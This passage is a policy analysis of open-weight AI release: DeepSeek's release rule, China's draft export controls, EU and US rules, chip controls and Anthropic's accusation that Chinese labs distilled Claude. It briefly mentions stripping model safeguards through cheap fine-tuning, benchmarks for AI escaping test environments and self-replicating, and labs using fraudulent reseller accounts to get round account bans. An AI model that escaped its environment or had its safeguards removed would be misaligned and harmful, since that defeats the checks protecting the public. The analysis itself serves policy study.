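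Tse and colleagues also want the companies that host, adapt and deploy models to have their own rules. Websites such as Hugging Face could verify users' identities or monitor how they use a model. But these sites don't reliably preserve a model's use restrictions when someone uploads a modified version. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm.

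### Who checks, and what a broken promise costs

DeepSeek checks its own compliance. The record of its safety margin is internal, and its own staff make up the committee that oversees the policy. Liu writes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

China has an outside tester in CAICT, a think tank under the country's industry ministry. CAICT invited companies to register for AI safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Such an assessment could confirm some of what a lab claims about a model, but a lab that expects a poor result can presumably decline.

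DeepSeek's earlier promises show that a developer can fall short of its commitments with few consequences. In December 2024, it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). They promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about their models' abilities and limits, and to take safety measures for open-source releases. A year later, DeepSeek published the weights of V3.2, which it said came close to the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the document that came with the model.

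This suggests that DeepSeek wasn't very open about V3.2's test results. It doesn't prove that the company broke its promise to test, since it may have tested the model privately. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing mark for its safety framework in the same month because the company had no public one. Users seem not to have minded much, since DeepSeek's models were still among the most used open models on OpenRouter in January.

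A more detailed policy makes a breach easier to recognise. If DeepSeek publishes weights that match the best closed model in cybersecurity, outsiders can run the tests themselves and ask to see the safety margin. They couldn't do this with a general promise to be responsible. But DeepSeek doesn't have to answer, and the weights will already be public.

### How many releases come with published safety results

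The best-known figure on disclosure comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. It found safety results for 31 of the models, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch.

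The smaller number matters more for open weights. Results that come out after launch can still help users and researchers, but they arrive too late for anyone to object to the release. Results came out after launch for 22 of the 31 models that had them.

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted a model only if its developer gave a number or a substantial conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model for safety didn't count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 that didn't qualify presumably had disclosures that were too vague.

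It also didn't apply a flagship's results to the other sizes and versions of the same model. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes tests only for the largest scores one out of ten. Counting each version separately is partly justified, because fine-tuning or compression can change how a model behaves. But small versions are often much less dangerous than the flagship, so the 3.6% figure makes disclosure look worse than it is for the models that matter most. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently.

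The figure also covers models without public weights, so it isn't a rate for open-weight models, although SemiAnalysis recorded which models had public weights. The 857 consist of 116 research models and 741 intended for products, and many date from before the companies had made any safety commitments. The review ended before Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and DeepSeek's new policy, so it can't show whether disclosure has improved since. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches.

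It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities in all three of cyber, biology and loss of control. This finding avoids most of the problems above, and it holds however one counts model sizes and versions. Some of the developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but a rival deciding whether to hold back cannot know that.

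### Why other labs might follow

Release rules have spread from one group of companies to another. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others promised to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what to do if they reached them. Only one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed. The Chinese commitments seven months later used similar and sometimes identical language, and Singer thinks that Seoul directly inspired them. They put less emphasis on red lines, but DeepSeek has now adopted red lines in its own policy.

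Developers' practices have also changed quite a lot over the past year. In December 2025, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud division had no public safety framework. By December 2026, DeepSeek had published its policy and Z.ai had helped write a framework for open-weight developers. Closed labs were accepting delays too. Liu reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work.

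DeepSeek may be especially influential because other Chinese labs have copied it before. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* reports that engineers and executives at these labs repeatedly say they publish weights because of DeepSeek's example. The labs might also copy its conditions for release, but they have less reason to, because publishing weights brought them users and attention, and withholding weights does the opposite.

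In China a voluntary rule can also become a legal one. Singer notes that the industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments wrote recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects this has a reason to comply early, and perhaps to help write a rule it can accept.

### Why a rule might not last

According to The Decoder, Baidu switched to open release because of competition from successful open models. A lab that restricts its weights will face the same pressure. Inc. Russia points out that if DeepSeek closes its best model, customers who need to run a model on their own machines can turn to Alibaba or Moonshot.

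Restraint in one country also depends on what people believe about the other. Transformer argued that DeepSeek's silence about safety tests strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners, since dangerous models would exist anyway. The same reasoning applies equally to Chinese companies. A lab can justify going ahead if it has enough doubt about its rival's caution, and unpublished tests leave a lot of doubt.

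DeepSeek's rule will be easy to keep while its models trail the best open-weight ones, because they will be L1 and it can publish them after routine tests. The rule will be harder to keep at L3. Weights that match the best closed model would probably attract more users than anything DeepSeek has released so far, and the committee would have to give up those users over a safety margin that nobody can measure precisely. Its members will also know that another lab may publish something similar within a few months, which gives them a reason to accept a doubtful margin.

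## Government rules that apply when a model is released

A law that also bound Alibaba and Moonshot could relieve some of that pressure on DeepSeek's committee. A developer's home government can stop it from publishing weights, but other governments usually have to wait until the weights are online and then regulate the companies that sell, host or use the model. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so China's rules could affect what people can download more than any other country's.

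### What China's draft catalogue covers

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six of these as prohibited and 17 as restricted. Exporters would need a licence for the restricted ones.

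Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the entries in English. Prohibited entries include AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if it meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Restricted entries include AI that helps people find software flaws, the core technology of the largest models, and some AI chip designs.

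The entry on malicious code could affect general-purpose models. Its benchmarks cover writing attack code, escaping from test environments and self-replication, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A developer whose general-purpose model met them might not be able to export it at all. This gives Chinese labs a legal reason to limit their models' hacking skill, as several have done, although the draft doesn't make clear when a general-purpose model would count as an attack tool.

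The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Soon afterwards, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* that the consultation had ended, but didn't mention a final version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the catalogue as a proposal. The catalogue was probably still a draft in early December, though the firm's article is weak evidence because its wording suggests that the firm wrote it before the consultation closed.

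### The tests for a large model

A developer would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model passed any of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training or use. ChinaTalk (2026) compared the tests with the models Chinese labs had released by 20 October.

| Test | Chinese models that met it | Main weakness |
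|---|---|---|
| At least $10^{26}$ operations in training | None | Misses large models that use few of their parameters at a time |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | A lab can build a model just below the limit |
| World top ten on a mainstream ranking | Depends on the ranking | The draft doesn't name a ranking |

The largest Chinese training runs had used roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the limit. They use so little partly because many Chinese labs build mixture-of-experts models, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. The number of operations in training is roughly

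$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but only 95 billion are active at once, as its name indicates. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount it reported for the earlier Qwen3, that took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Reaching $10^{26}$ would have taken about 175 trillion tokens.

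The size test is therefore the one that matters for now. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above 2 trillion parameters in October, but ChinaTalk expected their next releases to exceed that size. Alibaba has said it will build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is much harder to predict. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency and possibly other qualities. A model could need a licence because it was among the ten safest in the world, and a fairly small model could need one because it was popular. Colville notes that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked first for use on OpenRouter, although its weights are already public and so fall outside the controls.

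According to Akin, the test uses the ranking at the time of export. A developer that publishes weights on launch day has no usage record yet, so it might avoid that part of the test. One that sells hosted access first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, could enter a top ten before it publishes the weights. This difference would slightly discourage staged release, which safety researchers generally favour.

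### "Important data" as a separate condition

The draft also covers models trained on what Chinese law calls important data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report, says the country's internet regulator defines this broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data, a higher category, is information whose leak would pose a particularly serious threat. A model trained on important data would be restricted, and one trained on core data would be prohibited.

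Bloomberg describes the restriction as applying to models that are trained on important data and also pass the size or ranking test. Both law firms treat the data condition as a separate reason for restriction, and they are probably right, because they work through the draft entry by entry. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so on the law firms' reading it is restricted even if Moonshot used no important data. A small medical model trained on sensitive health records could also be restricted, despite passing none of the size or ability tests. Neither model would need a licence on Bloomberg's reading.

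Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions to the data condition. One applies if the important data are lawfully available to the public. The other applies if these data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, don't substantially improve research into core technologies in their field, and don't reappear in the model's output. The developer must also take the necessary security measures. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 36 billion tokens, which could include a great deal of sensitive material. Neither exception lifts a restriction based on a model's size, computing or ranking.

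Outsiders can count an open-weight model's parameters from the file, but they can't tell from the weights how much important data went into it.

### Easier treatment for open release

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that China wanted to encourage open-source AI, in answers to reporters published by 凤凰网. The export controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Releasing restricted technology openly for the first time would qualify for automatic licensing, which the spokesperson said would let exporters proceed more or less as soon as they reported the export.

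The spokesperson also explained how the rules would apply to other ways of offering a restricted model abroad.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
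| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export, with an automatic licence promised |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer | An export, apparently with an ordinary licence |
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the controls |

Under this approach, a lab would apparently need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one foreign hospital under a contract with strict security terms, but could expect a licence almost at once to give the same weights to everyone, including criminals. That makes sense as a way to protect China's commercial technology while keeping its models popular, but little sense as a way to prevent misuse.

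Hosted access is outside the controls because the customer receives answers but not the model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a company would still need to check anything else it provided with the service, such as technical documents.

The rules could become stricter in practice without any change to the text. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology. It has one for imported goods, where approval usually takes ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but they could later use the licences to delay or block a release. China has done something similar before, when slow licensing of rare earth exports disrupted supplies around the world.

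China's draft export controls change nothing for copies that people have already downloaded. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls don't by themselves require businesses to stop using those copies. They could still affect the next version of a model. People outside China can keep training the public weights of Kimi K3, but if Moonshot improves them in China, the improved weights are new and would need a licence.

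### Registration before the rules are final

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and they must keep doing so until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement also covers exports they had started but not finished. Companies must state the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value. Each company judges for itself whether it needs to register.

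Registration is not an export licence, and the announcement doesn't say that the ministry will approve or refuse anything. Registration applies to sales of technology to foreign owners, licences for use abroad, and changes that put Chinese technology under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Open release isn't on the list, although publishing weights under a licence that foreigners can use arguably counts as licensing them for use abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

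At least one lab seems to have registered an open release. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. It appeared six days after the announcement and two days after DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run more efficiently, so DeepInfer was probably the release in question. The state broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly. Moonshot's publication of the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November is better evidence that registration doesn't stop large releases, since the model is well above the size limit.

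Companies do not have to report what a model could help an attacker do, so a lab can register without showing the ministry any safety tests. ChinaTalk thinks the government is collecting data to decide later what to license.

The wait for a final catalogue may have encouraged releases. The controls won't cover technology that is already public, so a lab with a very large model has a reason to publish it before they take effect, even if the lab might otherwise have spent more time testing.

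### The European Union's exemptions and where they end

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Offering the weights for download can count as placing a model on the market. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but they have had legal duties since August 2025.

The act exempts some open models from part of these duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

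| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical records for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

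A model needs more than open weights to qualify for the exemption. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts users above a certain scale or requires them to get a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 does both, so K3 probably wouldn't qualify even if it posed no systemic risk.

Europe's computing threshold is probably more important. It is a tenth of the one in China's draft, so a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, like the largest Chinese ones, is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but falls below the Chinese threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to show that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Many smaller open models stay below the European threshold, and their developers mainly have to follow the rules on copyright and the summary of training data.

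A company that modifies an open model can become responsible for it too. Under the guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For a model that took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is almost $7 \times 10^{24}$. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a few hundred training steps uses far less than that. The threshold spares small businesses a heavy burden, but it also exempts most people who make a model more dangerous from these duties.

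### What the Commission can do after a release

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, then require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

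A withdrawal order could make a developer take its weights off a download site, but it wouldn't delete copies on other people's computers. Companies that use those copies in their own products would still have to follow the act's rules for AI systems, which depend mostly on what a product does. A bank that used a withdrawn model to assess loan applications would have duties under the act, while someone using it at home for a private purpose would have almost none.

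The act is therefore most useful before a release, when the threat of a fine can still lead a developer to test the model and withhold its weights. After the release, enforcement can only punish the developer and discourage future unsafe releases.

### American policy since 2024

American policy has mostly favoured open release. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations to the government, along with the results of their safety tests. It asked the Commerce Department to study the publication of model weights but didn't forbid it.

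In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. The agency had found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

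That finding is now out of date, because the agency reached it before the release of DeepSeek R1 and before any open-weight model could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. The agency's recommendation to keep monitoring the risks holds up better, but President Trump revoked the 2023 order, including its reporting rule, on his first day back in office.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It called for federal support for open models, which it considered valuable to American influence abroad. It also directed CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate advanced models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks. The plan didn't require developers to pass a test before publishing weights.

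California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) goes further. Since January 2026, it has applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assessed catastrophic risks. The law covers making a model available for others to copy or modify, so open-weight models aren't exempt. But no Chinese model had crossed the threshold by October, so the law didn't apply in practice to the strongest open-weight models.

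An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt more directly with the problem of copies. It would have required developers to be able to fully shut down only those copies of a covered model that they controlled. Without that limit, nobody could have legally published a covered model's weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Proposals to ban Chinese models

American politicians have proposed both broad and narrow bans. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China, which could have made it a crime to download DeepSeek's weights. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that June, would stop federal agencies from using AI from China and other countries the US considers adversaries, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Several states have banned DeepSeek from government devices.

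The idea of a wider ban returned in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, and led to the open letters from technology companies and startups. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November recommendation was narrower and would restrict only new deployments in sensitive settings.

A ban on use by government agencies or power companies is fairly easy to enforce, because officials can inspect these organizations and write conditions into contracts. It also addresses the worry that a Chinese model might contain hidden flaws or give biased answers, because a power company can avoid those risks by not using the model. But such a ban does nothing about misuse, as Amodei argued in July.

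A ban on downloading would be much harder to enforce. It might also face a legal challenge, since the main American law on economic sanctions doesn't let the president block imports of information. It is unsettled whether weights count as information under that law.

The Commerce Department can also prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries. It used this power in June 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky had to stop selling its products in the US and, some weeks later, stop updating them, but people who already had the software could legally keep using it. Antivirus software soon becomes unreliable without updates, but a downloaded model doesn't, so a similar order against Moonshot would leave American users with a copy as capable as before.

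### Testing before release

A requirement to test models before release avoids some of these problems, because it can apply to a dangerous model from any country. Amodei's proposal would cover both open and closed models. But the US can compel testing before publication only from developers under its jurisdiction, so Moonshot could publish weights in Beijing without US approval.

Suppose a federal rule made American developers wait two months for tests but exempted Chinese open-weight models. If an American lab and a Chinese lab finished equally capable models on the same day, the Chinese one would be available first. During those two months, the tests would protect nobody from that capability, and some customers would choose the Chinese model. The American lab would also have a reason to oppose the rule. The exemption would do less harm if American labs were well ahead, because the tests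 would then cover new capabilities before a Chinese lab could release them.

Removing the exemption would help only partly. The government could require American cloud companies to offer only models that had passed its tests, and it could run the tests without a Chinese developer's cooperation. CAISI can download open weights and examine them as an attacker would, which is harder to do with a closed model, but by the time it can download them, attackers can too.

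China is in a better position to test Chinese models before they become public. It could add a safety test to its automatic licence for open releases, at least for models near the frontier. The draft, as the ministry has described it, includes no such test.

### Whether developers can simply release elsewhere

Critics argue that national rules push releases abroad. A company could move to a country with weaker rules, exclude the strict country from its licence, or leave the market to a foreign rival. There might then be just as many dangerous models, made by developers over whom the strict government has less influence.

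In July 2024 Meta said that, because of regulatory uncertainty, it wouldn't release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Its licences for Llama 3.2's multimodal models and for Llama 4 then withheld rights from people and companies based there. The case shows that a large company will give up European users of a free model, but it doesn't show that the AI Act drives developers away, because Meta's main concern at first was European privacy law.

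A government gets the least leverage from its market when a model is free. A lab that earns €50 million a year from European customers of its hosted service will probably spend €10 million to comply with European rules. If it only gives away weights, it loses no sales by excluding Europe. It may lose some influence, since developers there would be less likely to build on its model, but most companies value influence less than revenue.

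If a developer clearly excludes the EU when releasing a model, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines, and must meet the provider's obligations itself. Most companies would rather choose another model than take on those duties. The developer therefore loses European business users, even though the exclusion can't stop anyone in Europe from downloading a copy.

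Governments have more influence over hosts, because most people use the largest models through a cloud company, which has offices, bank accounts and customers to lose. A rule for Amazon's cloud division can affect thousands of businesses at once. China's draft might also affect which models hosts offer. Shivam cites Colville's view that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships in which foreign cloud companies offer the most capable Chinese open-weight models.

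Attackers can still look for a careless host, and a model removed from Hugging Face would probably remain available on ModelScope, Alibaba's similar site in China. Rules for markets and hosts can therefore determine which models businesses use, but they only make misuse less convenient.

Moving abroad is also harder for developers than the objection implies. ChinaTalk describes Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. The deal was reversed after Chinese authorities reviewed it. Under the draft catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence if it involved restricted technology, so a lab couldn't escape the rules just by registering in another country. Its engineers might still leave individually and take their knowledge with them.

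The objection is therefore strongest against rules in countries with many users but few leading labs. It is weaker against China, which can stop a model before anyone downloads it. If China blocked its best open-weight models, American and European developers could eventually fill the gap, but in December Amazon's Ergo was almost three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese government has the most power to delay open-weight capability, but its draft gives open release one of the easiest routes abroad.

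## Controls on chips, distillation and unpublished weights

The United States can't forbid Moonshot from publishing a model in Beijing, but it can limit Moonshot's access to the chips used to train one. American labs can also try to stop Moonshot from training on their models' answers. These measures can affect even a lab that accepts no release norms, because they change what it can build. But they hold back a lab's closed or harmless models as much as its dangerous open ones.

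### From a chip limit to a later release

The US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The computing in a training run depends on the number of chips $n$, the operations each chip can do per second $s$, the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice $u$, and the length of the run in seconds $t$:

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

A lab with fewer or slower chips can train for longer, but its model may be out of date by the time it finishes. If it uses less computing instead, the model will usually be less capable. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that China can make only a limited number of chips, so it can't build more powerful models than the US without American chips. He expected only an indirect benefit against the misuse of open models.

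A chip limit mostly delays a capability, because better training methods keep reducing the computing that a given capability requires. Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, and a restricted lab learns the new methods as quickly as its rival. If the rival has $k$ times as much computing, the restricted lab reaches the same capability later by

$$d = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

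If $g$ is 3, a lab with half its rival's computing is about 8 months behind, and a lab with a fifth is about 18 months behind. Defenders have those extra months to prepare before the restricted lab publishes its weights. Limiting the lab's chips does little once the weights are public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and an attacker outside China can rent them.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

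The controls have never completely cut China off from advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese buyers legally obtain large volumes of the chips and get around the limits by using cloud computing. China also remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment, despite restrictions.

As the US tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) suggests that smugglers probably moved some of these chips on to China, but points out that Chinese companies could more easily rent the chips in those countries.

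The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had not clearly barred Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. In October 2023 it banned exports of these chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly say that renting counted. Its older guidance said that a company selling computing power wasn't exporting anything, because it didn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but it didn't ban the practice outright.

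Chinese companies also had other ways to get chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, discussed two of them on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026. The government had just patched a loophole for overseas subsidiaries, but a gap in the rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, was still open.

### The November rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule on remote access, which takes effect while the public can still comment on it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data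 centre later starts renting them to such companies. Data centres already renting them more computing power than the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date of 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The limit equals the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as TechCrunch calculated in a report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Together they can do about $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a lab achieves 40% of that, a training run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about the size of the largest Chinese runs, would take

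$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{0.4 \times 7.5 \times 10^{17}} \approx 6.7 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}$$

or just over two years. Lower-precision arithmetic might halve that. A lab that stays below the limit therefore can't train a large model quickly on rented chips, though it can run experiments and fine-tune finished models. It also can't split one run among several small data centres, because BIS counts centres that share a workload as one.

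Under the rule, suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the sale. The rule makes it harder for foundries to treat advanced chips designed by Chinese companies as exempt from the controls.

BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have let it control rented computing. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so BIS is now claiming a power it had apparently thought it needed Congress to grant. It also claims that the 2023 rule already banned the practice. If a court disagrees, Chinese labs could go back to renting.

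Even if the rule survives, it can't affect models that labs have already trained, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published twelve days before BIS released the rule. Any effect on open models will probably appear in 2027.

### Whether chip limits have delayed open models

The House committee says that China's weaker chipmaking leads to weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud computing and less capable models. The available measurements are consistent with this. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July it found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

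But in July, within a day of its launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a ranking of front-end coding. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes this as a first for a Chinese model. The ranking covers only one skill, but Moonshot reached the top despite almost four years of chip controls. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that controls can delay rivals but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. It cites the continued release of better Chinese models and their large share of downloads. The releases are relevant, but the downloads are weak evidence about delay because people also choose models for their price and licence.

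None of this shows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. A lag of several months could have other causes, such as less experience or less money. Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, yet by Raschka's figures its open-weight model Ergo was further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so plentiful chips aren't enough to produce a leading open model. Moonshot's success also doesn't show that strict controls would fail, because Chinese labs could rent foreign chips throughout this period.

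Anthropic says instead that the progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on abilities they extracted from American models, so it isn't evidence that chip controls have failed. That could be true, but it makes the case for controls hard to test, because supporters can treat any lag in Chinese models as evidence that controls work and attribute any catching up to distillation. Settling the matter would require measuring how much the labs gained from distillation.

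### Why distillation needs less computing

A model trained from scratch learns from trillions of tokens of mixed text, most of which has little to do with any one skill. Reinforcement learning is more focused but still wasteful, because the model has to attempt a hard problem many times before it finds a solution to learn from. In distillation, a stronger model supplies worked solutions to the exact problems the lab cares about, and that model's host runs the chips that produce them.

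The February claim by Anthropic gives a sense of the scale. The company counted about 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens (an assumption), that makes 32 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. For a model with 95 billion active parameters, training on them once would take

$$6 \times (95 \times 10^9) \times (32 \times 10^9) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

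The 750 rented chips that the November rule allows could do this in about 17 hours. The rule therefore does much more to stop a lab from training a large model than from improving one by distillation.

A lab that distills another model still needs chips. It needs a capable starting model, which it usually has to train itself. Some of the accused labs also seem to have used Claude to grade their own models' answers or to generate tasks for reinforcement learning. In those cases, the lab's model still has to make all the attempts on the lab's own chips. For this reason, Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation.

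### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

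| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | What Anthropic says identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Account data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
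| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic caught MiniMax distilling Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic said it was publishing the evidence, but its post describes the account data without showing it, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation. Still, the post is specific enough that the three companies could have disputed particular points, and Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same people at work on their own platforms.

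The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a lab gained. MiniMax made more than 80 times as many as DeepSeek but didn't necessarily learn 80 times as much. Only the labs could test the effect directly, by training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results. Nobody outside the companies seems to have published an estimate. Amodei later wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but he gave no calculation. The February post doesn't mention Z.ai, which released one of the strongest open models four months later. That omission doesn't show how Z.ai trained the model, but it is a reason not to assume that every strong Chinese model depends on Claude.

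Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This matters less for open weights, because users can remove whatever safeguards the lab adds. The larger concern is that distillation helps labs publish more capable models sooner. It probably transfers hacking skills more easily than knowledge of biological weapons, because Claude would refuse many requests for help with such weapons but will readily write code, and coding skill is useful for hacking.

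### Where ordinary technique ends

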